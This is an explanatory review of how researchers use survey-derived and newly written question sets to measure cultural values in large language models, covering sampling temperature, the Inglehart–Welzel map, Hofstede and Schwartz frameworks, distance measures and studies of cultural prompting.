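# Cultural values in large language models and how question sets are used to detect them

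## What it means to ask a language model about its values

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to continue a piece of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft letters and summarise documents, and also ask them for advice on matters where cultures disagree, such as marriage, religion and how much a grown child owes a parent. Researchers want to know whether the answers favour some cultures over others. They usually test this with a question set, which is a fixed collection of questions that they put to each model in a standard way so that they can score and compare the answers.

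In this field, a value is a standing preference about what is good or important, such as a preference for obedience over independence in children. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), that values apply across many situations, unlike an opinion about one policy, and that people rank them, so a hard choice shows which of two good things matters more to someone. Researchers have only a model's answers to study, so "value" here means a preference that shows in those answers, without assuming anything about what produces them.

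### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. With a closed question, which allows only a number or one of the listed options, the first token may be the whole answer.

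Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, "neither" 30% and "disagree" 10%. If the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), the model agrees every time. If the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), the model agrees about six times in ten. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

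*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the split in the example sharpens to about 78, 20 and 2%, and at 2 it flattens to about 47, 33 and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two researchers can therefore ask the same model the same question and report different results because they chose different temperatures.

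Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They differed because the way servers group requests slightly alters the arithmetic. This matters more for long answers, where one changed token alters everything after it. In *GYROval*'s own tests, where models only had to choose between two options, repeated runs at temperature zero hardly varied.

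The probabilities result from at least two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text by authors who disagree on many subjects. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, which usually means being helpful, polite and careful on sensitive subjects. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell which stage produced a given answer.

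Post-training also teaches models to refuse some questions, or to reply that an AI has no personal views. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, discarded refusals and malformed answers and asked again. This is harmless if refusals are random, but if a model mostly refuses questions about abortion or religion, its score on those questions reflects only the times it answered. Refusals also depend on the form of the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on personal dilemmas and got 840 answers and no refusals.

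### Default values, cultural knowledge and role-play

The World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey run since 1981, asks people how much they agree that "adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) uses this item with language models as part of a wider study of bias. A researcher could ask a model this question in at least three ways, and each measures something different.

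| Wording | What the answer shows | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you agree that adult children have this duty?" | The values the model expresses by default | Nothing: no answer is correct, though a researcher can see which country's answers it resembles |
| "What percentage of adults in India would choose each option?" | What the model knows about a culture | The survey results for India |
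| "You are a person from India. Do you agree?" | How well the model can answer as a member of that culture | The spread of real people's answers, over many questions or many runs |

Researchers call the last approach cultural prompting. A model could do well on one row of the table and badly on another. For example, it might favor independence from parents when the prompt names no country, estimate the Indian survey results accurately, and still give the same answers, favoring duty to parents, for every Indian respondent it is asked to play.

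The prompts in actual studies are not always this distinct. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses the prompt "How would someone from <COUNTRY_NAME> answer the following question", which could be a request for a prediction or for a performance. Daryani and colleagues' baseline prompt names no country but refers to "a population of adults", so it elicits a description of people in general. That is close to a default, but not quite the same as asking the model for its own view.

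In their results, naming a country still brought the models' answers much closer to that country's survey results. They asked four 2026 models (Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus) about 40 countries and placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. With no country named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced that distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. So a model whose default answers are far from a society's position may still describe that society fairly well when asked about it.

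A language model can describe roughly how a group's opinions divide but fail to reproduce that division when it answers repeatedly as a member of the group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister et al., 2024) calls this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tested newer models on behavioural-science tasks, most general-purpose models still described human answers more accurately than they simulated them. The main exceptions were models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second at simulating and last at describing.

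Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the gap on WVS questions with three openly available models. They told each model to respond as a typical member of a country, then compared the percentages it wrote out with the probabilities it gave to the answer options. On 37% of questions, the answer with the highest written percentage was not the one with the highest probability. On the question about parents, for example, a model might write that most people in the country agree strongly, but give "agree" the highest probability when answering as one of them.

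The two methods were about equally good at picking a country's most common answer, but the written percentages came closer to the real spread of answers. On entropy, a measure that rises as answers spread more evenly over the options, real people's answers scored 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the option probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. The option probabilities therefore showed far too little disagreement within the role-played country. A model can also match a country closely without any information about it. When Liu and colleagues named no country, one model's percentages matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions. Mongolians' survey answers are spread almost evenly, so any model that spreads its percentages across the options will resemble them.

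Role-play also raises the question of whose answers the model should match. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about both their own values and what they believed their community expected. Telling models to take on a cultural or demographic role brought their answers closer to the human ones, but a random subset of real participants still matched them much more closely. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. For example, one of the study's sample principles is that people in Singapore are encouraged to care for their parents as a family responsibility, and a person could report that norm accurately while privately thinking it too demanding.

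A model can also know something without using it unprompted. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, a deliberately simple case in which each country has a standard answer. The user's messages contained hints such as a French shop or phone number, and the model had to state, for instance, a temperature shown in a picture. After one hint the best models in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they almost always could, but they chose that country's units much less often. Instructing the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap, at least in the larger ones, so they already knew the user's country and its units but had not connected the two. Units are much simpler than values, but *The Culture Within* (2026) raises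 the same possibility for social norms, which a model may encode internally without relying on them when it answers.

In ordinary use, people rarely ask a model to adopt a persona. They ask for help, and the reply draws on the model's defaults, its knowledge and whatever it has picked up about the user. The default answer to a value question therefore partly depends on who seems to be asking. One dilemma in Jeripity Venkata's study is about an eldest child who has a chance to work abroad but has ageing parents at home. The study varied the language of the question and whether it ended with a sentence such as "I am from India". For all three models, the stated country had a larger estimated effect than the language, although the comparison is rough because the version with neither cue existed only for the United States.

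### Three theories behind the questions

Most question sets borrow their idea of culture from one of three research traditions, all built to study people.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used surveys repeated over decades to map societies on two axes. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values reflects how important religious doctrine is in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values reflects how free people are from obligations to relatives when they plan their lives. *EthosGPT* (2025) asked a language model a typical question from these surveys, "How important is God in your life?", answered from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very important). Ten such indicators determine a society's position on the map. Researchers can apply the same calculation to a model's answers, and it has often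 placed the default answers near those of rich Western countries.

The question about parents does not fit neatly on one axis, because strong ties between parents and children are typical of the traditional pole, while freedom from family obligations belongs to self-expression. Schwartz objects to one component of the map, in which people choose the most important goals for their country, because their choices shift with the economy. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialist changed substantially. Such an item may reflect current inflation as well as lasting values.

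Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used questionnaires from IBM employees to derive dimensions on which national cultures differ. They include individualism and power distance, roughly how far people accept that power is unequal. Many of the questions are about work. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of various features from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).

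According to Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page, the questionnaire is meant for comparing samples from two or more societies, matched on everything except culture. It is "not a personality questionnaire", and it gives no meaningful result for an individual or for one country alone. These limits make it hard to justify giving the questionnaire to a single model and concluding that the model is individualist. Comparing several models, or one model playing several nationalities, is closer to the intended use, but it is hard to say what a matched sample of language models would be.

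Schwartz's theory describes individuals by which of ten basic values they put above others. Each value is defined by a goal. The goal of self-direction is independent thought and action, for example, and the goal of conformity is restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations. In the European Social Survey's version of the Schwartz questionnaire, respondents hear 21 short portraits of people and say how much each person is like them. One self-direction portrait, reproduced by the German social-science institute GESIS, describes someone to whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative is important".

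Schwartz lists "honoring parents and elders" under conformity, but a person might also look after a parent out of benevolence, which covers the welfare of people one is close to, or for family security. Because different values can lead to the same answer, Schwartz warns against inferring someone's basic values from a single opinion.

Didenko and colleagues call the three frameworks "mutually non-translatable". A devout inventor and an equally inventive atheist can both score high on self-direction, yet the first rates God's importance at 10 and the second at 1, so no formula can convert a self-direction score into a position on the religious axis. The scores also describe different things, depending on the framework: a society's position relative to other societies, a difference between matched groups, or one person's priorities. Country averages may well correlate across frameworks, but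 that pattern comes from the histories of human societies, and a model's answers need not follow it.

Scores can be hard to compare even within one tradition. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested three scales from Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire in 57 countries and found that the country scores correlated only weakly with other scores for the same dimensions. Anyone who reports that a model is "individualist" therefore needs to name the questionnaire, and preferably its version.

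### Two meanings of "embedded" values

Papers in this field often describe values as "embedded" in a model. Some researchers mean that the model has a stable disposition that a good question set can detect. Others mean only that the model's answers form a pattern, which the questions help create.

Didenko and colleagues take the former view, describing cultural value orientation as a "discrete, measurable behavioral property" of language models. They gave twenty models short scenarios with two acceptable choices and calculated each model's pole share, the proportion of scenarios in which it chose the option representing one end of a value axis. Changing the topic, role, language or temperature could move the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. This evidence supports calling one model more secular than another much better than it supports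 calling a model "70% secular".

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (University of Sydney, 2026), argues for the other reading, that a model contains no fixed answers and the prompt helps to make the answer a researcher records. Part of the evidence comes from two Google models from 2022. LaMDA's answers about family diverged when the question changed from "important" to "not important" or "unimportant", and PaLM's answers about religion were similarly sensitive to wording. Both models are now old, and current ones may not share this instability. Didenko and colleagues' stable rankings are newer evidence against the strongest form of Johnson's view. But all of their scenarios offered two options in a fixed order, so the rankings might partly reflect how each model handles that format.

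Some change in a model's answers between situations is compatible with a stable disposition, since people's answers change too. Yao and colleagues used participants' Schwartz questionnaires to predict which of two values the same person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants put conformity ahead of self-direction when the topic was law and rights, but did the reverse for personal life choices. Few would conclude that these people have no values. If a model's answers flip when only the phrasing changes, they are much harder to reconcile with a stable disposition.

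## Human values surveys given to models

The simplest way to get a question set is to borrow one that people have already answered. A researcher takes questions from an international survey, puts them to a model, and calculates how close its answers are to each country's average. The researcher doesn't have to decide which answers are right. However, this method only measures resemblance. It might show that a model answers more like Swedes than like Pakistanis, but not why, or whether the model favours Swedish values when it helps someone write a letter.

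### Fill-in-the-blank sentences

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, describe their study as the first to measure cultural values in large language models. The three models they tested (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) could not hold a conversation. They had learned language by guessing words that their developers had hidden in sentences, so the researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a gap. Hofstede's question about having enough time for personal or home life became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". The score was the difference between the log probabilities of two words that could fill the gap:

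score = log *P*(important) − log *P*(unimportant)

The score is about 1.1 if a model gives "important" a probability of 30% and "unimportant" 10%, and zero if the two words are equally likely.

The researchers did this for the 24 questions in Hofstede's questionnaire and more than 200 from the World Values Survey. They then machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each standing for one country, such as Greek for Greece, Urdu for Pakistan and Vietnamese for Vietnam. They reasoned that a model would have picked up Greek values from Greek text. To check, they ranked the 13 countries by the model's scores and again by the survey results, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

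The models' scores differed between languages, but not in the way that people's answers differ between countries. The correlation ρ ranged from −0.44 to 0.38 on Hofstede's six dimensions and from −0.38 to 0.50 on the World Values Survey topics. None of these correlations was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, ρ has to reach roughly 0.56 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate agreement. On the World Values Survey topics, 24 of the 33 correlations were positive, which may indicate weak agreement, but on Hofstede's dimensions nine were positive and nine negative. The models' scores also agreed poorly with each other. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet their rankings of countries on individualism had a correlation of −0.14.

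Part of the problem may be that a language is a poor stand-in for a country. Bengali represented Bangladesh in the study, but tens of millions of Indians speak it too. Arora and colleagues also point out that a small and unrepresentative group of editors writes each Wikipedia. The problem persists in much newer multilingual models. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked such a model moral questions in several languages, and its answers were still closest to those of people in rich Western democracies.

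### Three ways to measure distance

By 2023 researchers could give models survey questions almost as pollsters had written them and read off the probability of each answer letter. They treated these probabilities like the percentages of a population that chose each option. Three studies from that year each used a different method to measure the distance between two sets of percentages.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a question set called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in American polls by the Pew Research Center. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one set of percentages into the other, counting how many steps along the answer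 scale each share has to move. With *N* answer options, the largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so they defined the alignment on a question as

alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

and averaged it over all questions. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always picks the next option down, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

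Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to other countries. Their set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, and they put it to a single model from Anthropic, their employer. They defined similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This compares each set of percentages, *P* and *Q*, with the average of the two, *M*:

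JS(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ))

This formula does not use the order of the options. In the example above, the model that answers "a fair amount" and the model that answers "not at all" would get the same score, which is a poor result for an ordered scale. But many poll questions have options with no natural order, such as "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" and "not a moral issue", and counting the steps between them makes little sense.

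*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) put each World Values Survey question to one of OpenAI's GPT models 1,000 times and averaged its answers. It also averaged the answers of 94,278 people by nation, across 65 nations. After putting 262 variables on a common scale, it measured the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the model's averages and each nation's. This method misses disagreement within a country, because a country split evenly between two extremes has the same average as one where everyone is in the middle. All three measures also treat each question separately, so they ignore whether people who give a certain answer to one question tend to give a certain answer to another.

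Despite these differences, the two international studies had similar results. The Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The GPT model in *Which Humans?* was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues also found that the more culturally distant a nation was from the United States, the less closely the model's answers matched that nation's (*r* = −0.70 across 49 nations). They describe this as a bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. The match was also closer for nations with higher income per person (*r* = 0.85), so it is hard to tell from these data whether the bias is towards Western nations or rich ones.

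A model's answers can be closer to one country's than to any other's and still be far from them. In a further analysis, Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to 20 underlying dimensions, and the GPT model was an outlier from every human population on two of them.

Within the United States, Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups was more representative of the whole public than any model was. Which group a model resembled most depended partly on post-training. Ada, a small OpenAI model trained only to predict text, scored 0.833 for similarity to people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.807 for those earning $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003, whose post-training used human ratings, was instead slightly closer to the higher earners, scoring 0.708 for them and 0.692 for the lower earners. Both scores are lower than ada's because text-davinci-003 typically put more than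 99% of its probability on a single option, which poorly matches any population with divided opinions.

The effect of post-training on whose opinions a model resembles probably depends on who gives the feedback and what they reward. OpenAI's later models answered like educated, well-off liberals, which matched the published demographics of the people who had rated answers for the company. But AI21's post-trained model behaved much like its untuned ones, and Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that varying the amount of feedback training in Anthropic's model had no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled.

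Durmus and colleagues also tried naming a country in the prompt, asking, for example, "How would someone from Russia answer?" Averaged over all questions, the model's answers then most closely matched those from the named country, but individual answers could still be badly wrong. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's default answer was much more liberal, giving that option only 0.8%. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model shifted to a conservative stereotype, giving 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians had chosen.

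### Placing a model on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compares models with people using ten survey questions and plots the results on one chart. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, covers five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. Its human data come from the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), which merges the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. The study used 393,536 sets of answers collected between 2005 and 2022, and the data were complete enough to place 107 countries and territories on the chart.

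The ten questions are the ones used to make the Inglehart–Welzel map. In the standard version, the first five in this table mainly determine a country's position between survival and self-expression values, and the last five mainly determine its position between traditional and secular-rational values.

| Item | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) |
| Trust in people | Most people can be trusted, or one needs to be very careful |
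| Signing a petition | Have done it, might do it, or would never do it |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
| Post-materialist index | The two most important of four national goals: order, more say for the people, fighting rising prices, free speech |
| Importance of God | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
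| National pride | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) |
| Greater respect for authority | A good thing, don't mind, or a bad thing |
| Autonomy index | Up to five of eleven qualities to encourage in children; independence and determination count one way, obedience and religious faith the other |

Some questions in human values surveys don't apply to a language model, such as how proud it is of its nationality or whether it has signed a petition. Tao and colleagues therefore opened each prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They repeated the questions with nine variants of that sentence, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results. They couldn't do this for GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the variants. They set the temperature to 0 and told the models to answer without giving reasons.

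The route from ten answers to a point on the map has four steps:

1. Standardise each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts a scale of 1 to 4 and a scale of 1 to 10 on the same footing.
2. Combine the ten standardised answers into two scores, PC1 and PC2. Each score is a weighted sum, and the weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the sums that keep as much as possible of the variation between people. A further adjustment, varimax rotation, makes each question count mainly towards one of the two. The researchers fitted the weights to the human data and then applied the same weights to the models.
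3. Rescale the scores to the units of the published map: *x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. Higher *x* means more self-expression, and higher *y* means more secular.
4. Measure the straight-line distance to each country: *d* = √((*x*ₘ − *x*꜀)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)²), where m is the model and c the country.

For example, a model with component scores of 1.5 and 0.5 is at about (3.1, 0.8). A country at (1.1, −0.7) is 2 units away on one axis and 1.5 on the other, so the straight-line distance is 2.5.

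The second step loses a lot of information, because the two components keep only 39% of the variation in people's answers. Johnson quotes Inglehart's figure that the map's two dimensions explain 71% of the variation between societies. The two figures are compatible because averaging over a country removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves the broad patterns that the map was designed to show. The calculation, though, treats a model's ten answers as if one person had given them. Two models can land on the same spot with quite different answers, for instance if one expresses more trust and the other more acceptance of homosexuality.

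The answer format also affects the results. On the trust question, a model must choose one of two options, so it counts as either completely trusting or completely distrustful, while a country's average always falls in between. A few such choices in the same direction can make a model appear more extreme than its "opinions" would justify. Daryani and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 study by asking models what percentage of people would choose each option.

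All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands. The models varied more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were relatively secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average.

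When OpenAI's models were prompted to answer as "an average human being", they described someone about three units more inclined to self-expression than the average person surveyed. Because the component scores average zero over the people surveyed, the average respondent would sit at about (0.38, −0.01). *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) gives the average position of Tao and colleagues' models as (3.35, 0.50). Its own tests of twelve models reproduced the Western lean, although the exact coordinates varied. The gap reflects a mistake about humanity as much as the models' own preferences, and the design cannot separate the two.

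A survey also cannot identify why a model's answers lean a certain way. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models' lean towards self-expression could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of an American development team. They also speculate that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular and that additional rule-based rewards made GPT-4 less so. But successive models differ in many ways, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later ones. Finding the cause would require changing one factor while holding the rest fixed.

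People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their behaviour outside it, which is partly why social scientists trust the questions. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a model, whose answer of "8" to a question about abortion may not predict the advice it would give someone considering one.

### What naming a country changed

Tao and colleagues then repeated the questions with cultural prompting, using "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand" and equivalent prompts for the other countries and territories. They measured how far each set of answers was from the country or territory it was meant to represent.

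| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country improved GPT-3's results for more countries than GPT-4o's, but it reduced GPT-3's average error by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining average error of 1.57 was still about equal to the distance between its default position and Uruguay's.

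The average also hides large differences between countries. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, an excellent match. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland had similar increases. The default answers already fitted these countries, so there was little room for improvement. But GPT-4o missed by more than two units when asked to answer as a Finn, so its default match probably did not come from knowing much about Finns. It may have exaggerated what it associates with the country, as Anthropic's model did with Russia, though the distance alone does not show in which direction the answers moved. The distance also rose for Taiwan, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though Taiwan was already far from the default.

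*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the map and the distance calculation with openly available models and adds software that designs the prompts. Newer commercial models may do better, since the four that Daryani and colleagues tested generally came close to a country's latest survey position when the prompt named the country. Their results are hard to compare with Tao and colleagues' because they weighted the questions equally and did not rescale, which puts the distances in different units. They also asked for percentages where Tao and colleagues asked for a single answer, which may account for part of any improvement.

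Daryani and colleagues then tested whether the models' picture of a country is up to date, using two decades of World Values Survey data from 40 countries. When the prompt gave no year, the models' positions for a country tended to lag several years behind the latest survey. When the prompt named a year, the models reproduced only part of the real change, added movement in countries where little had happened, and rarely captured a reversal. Even in the human data, the researchers could not classify the paths of 19 of the 40 countries after allowing for sampling error.

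### Country or social position

Almost all of this work treats a country as a single point. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that averaging people within a country hides how much they disagree, and call this a necessary simplification. A model may appear to resemble Sweden more than Bulgaria only because Sweden has more graduates, fewer believers and higher incomes. A secular, well-paid graduate in Sofia might be as close to the model as one in Stockholm.

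Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this with individual answers from the 2023 and 2024 round of the European Social Survey, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because its questions and published results are probably in the models' training text. They chose 47 questions on values and opinions, including the 21 Schwartz portraits and questions on trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights, and asked ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral each question 20 times. They used each model's most common answer and dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered.

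For each person and question, similarity depends on the gap between the person's answer and the model's:

similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 4, the person scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, on that question. The person's alignment with the model is the average of these scores over all questions.

Overall alignment ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but these scores do not rank the models by how well they represent Europeans. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The differences between groups of people are more informative. Wightman and colleagues found that these were broadly similar across models and held up when the researchers accounted for variation in the models'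 answers.

The largest gap was between countries. People in Sweden scored 0.09 higher on average than people in Bulgaria, which is a little under half a point per question on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income. Men and women differed by less than 0.01. Better educated, richer and less religious people were generally closer to the models, so a tilt like the one Santurkar and colleagues saw in OpenAI's 2022 models also appears in current models and in Europe.

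To test whether Sweden's advantage came from the kinds of people who live there, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. This barely brought the country averages closer together, which suggests that social make-up explains little of the difference between them. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241, and the largest change for any model was still small. So a graduate in Sofia and a similar graduate in Stockholm tend to differ in how closely they match a model, at least as far as the survey's categories can capture "similar".

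The researchers also tried to predict each person's alignment score from their country and 15 social traits recorded in the survey, including education, income, occupation, religion and age. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6), with the other models between 15% and 22%. This was about as much as all the social traits combined explained, or more. Country and social traits together explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model, so they carry different information, and a study that records only one of them misses a good deal. Even with both, more than half of the variation between individuals remained unexplained for every model.

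Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the Schwartz portraits, which describe people who care about, say, tradition or equal treatment without mentioning any particular policy. Country then explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to the social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. One likely reason for the drop is that answers about gay adoption or European unification reflect a country's current politics and media as well as its people's values. A Swede and a Bulgarian may both say that equal treatment matters a great deal to them and still disagree about whether a gay couple should be able to adopt a child, but a researcher comparing them with a model would see that difference only on the full question set.

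## Question sets written for language models

Around 2023, many researchers began writing new questions for language models instead of borrowing them from surveys of people, though the older practice continues. Of the fourteen question sets that Didenko and colleagues reviewed, five consist of newly written items, five put human questionnaires directly to models, and four reuse established tests, survey data or existing collections of items. Writing new items avoids some of the faults of survey questions, but researchers must then decide for themselves what makes a good item and a fair score.

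### Problems with borrowed questions

One worry is that models have seen the questionnaires during training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including a 40-item version of Schwartz's value portraits. They gave each model the name of a questionnaire and an item number and asked for the item's text. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the real wording than a generic definition of the trait would be (0.31 against 0.32 on a similarity scale), but GPT-5 scored 0.56. GPT-5 also filled in a missing keyword correctly for 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%.

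The models were much better at telling what an item was for. They matched items to traits almost perfectly, and when told to aim for a particular score, they missed it by 0.45 points on average, compared with about 1.7 points for random answers on a five-point scale. Han and colleagues treat this as contamination, but a model could recognize that a portrait of an inventive person is about creativity without having memorized it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) calls it item transparency when a model can tell what a question measures, and treats it as a weakness. Such a model could give whichever answer looks best, although hitting a target score on request doesn't show that it aims for one unprompted. The World Values Survey was not among the four questionnaires, so these results provide little evidence about whether memory affects a model's place on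 the cultural map.

General questions also let a model avoid taking a side. If asked whether long-term job satisfaction matters more than immediate perks, it can reply that this depends on the person. In *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) put 60 such questions to GPT-4 without answer options, and in about five out of six answers it discussed both sides and chose neither. Other questions, like the cultural map's items on national pride and petitions, don't really apply to a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) take this objection further in *Position*, arguing that human tests rest on theories about behaviour shaped by having a body and living among other people, so the traits they measure may not carry over to a model.

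The main argument against writing new questions is that they lack the validation of the old ones. Developers of a psychological test try the items on a sample of the people the test is meant for, check that answers to items about the same trait correlate, and drop the items that don't fit. A new scenario about a family quarrel has usually had no such testing, so its "individualist" label rests only on the writer's judgement.

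New questions also lack human answers for comparison. Wang and colleagues instead divided Hofstede's published country scores by 100 and compared them with the models' results. This treats a model that chooses the individualist option in 56% of scenarios as equivalent to a country that scores 56 on Hofstede's index, even though the two numbers come from different questions and calculations.

How much this loss matters depends on whether the original validation applied to models. Sühr and colleagues point out that validation holds only for the population on which the developers calibrated the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends writing new tests that resemble the tasks models do, while keeping the theory behind the human test so that the items cover every part of the trait.

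### Who writes and translates the questions

The cheapest way to produce a question set is to have a language model write it. For the question set CDEval, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions on Hofstede's six dimensions in seven areas of life, including family, work and the arts. Besides power distance and individualism, the dimensions are uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), masculinity (Hofstede's term for valuing achievement and assertiveness over cooperation and care), long-term orientation and indulgence. Each question has two options, one for each end of a dimension. Students in the research group checked and edited the results, leaving 2,953 questions. The measurements therefore depend partly on how GPT-4 portrays concepts such as individualism, and GPT-4 was also one of the models tested.

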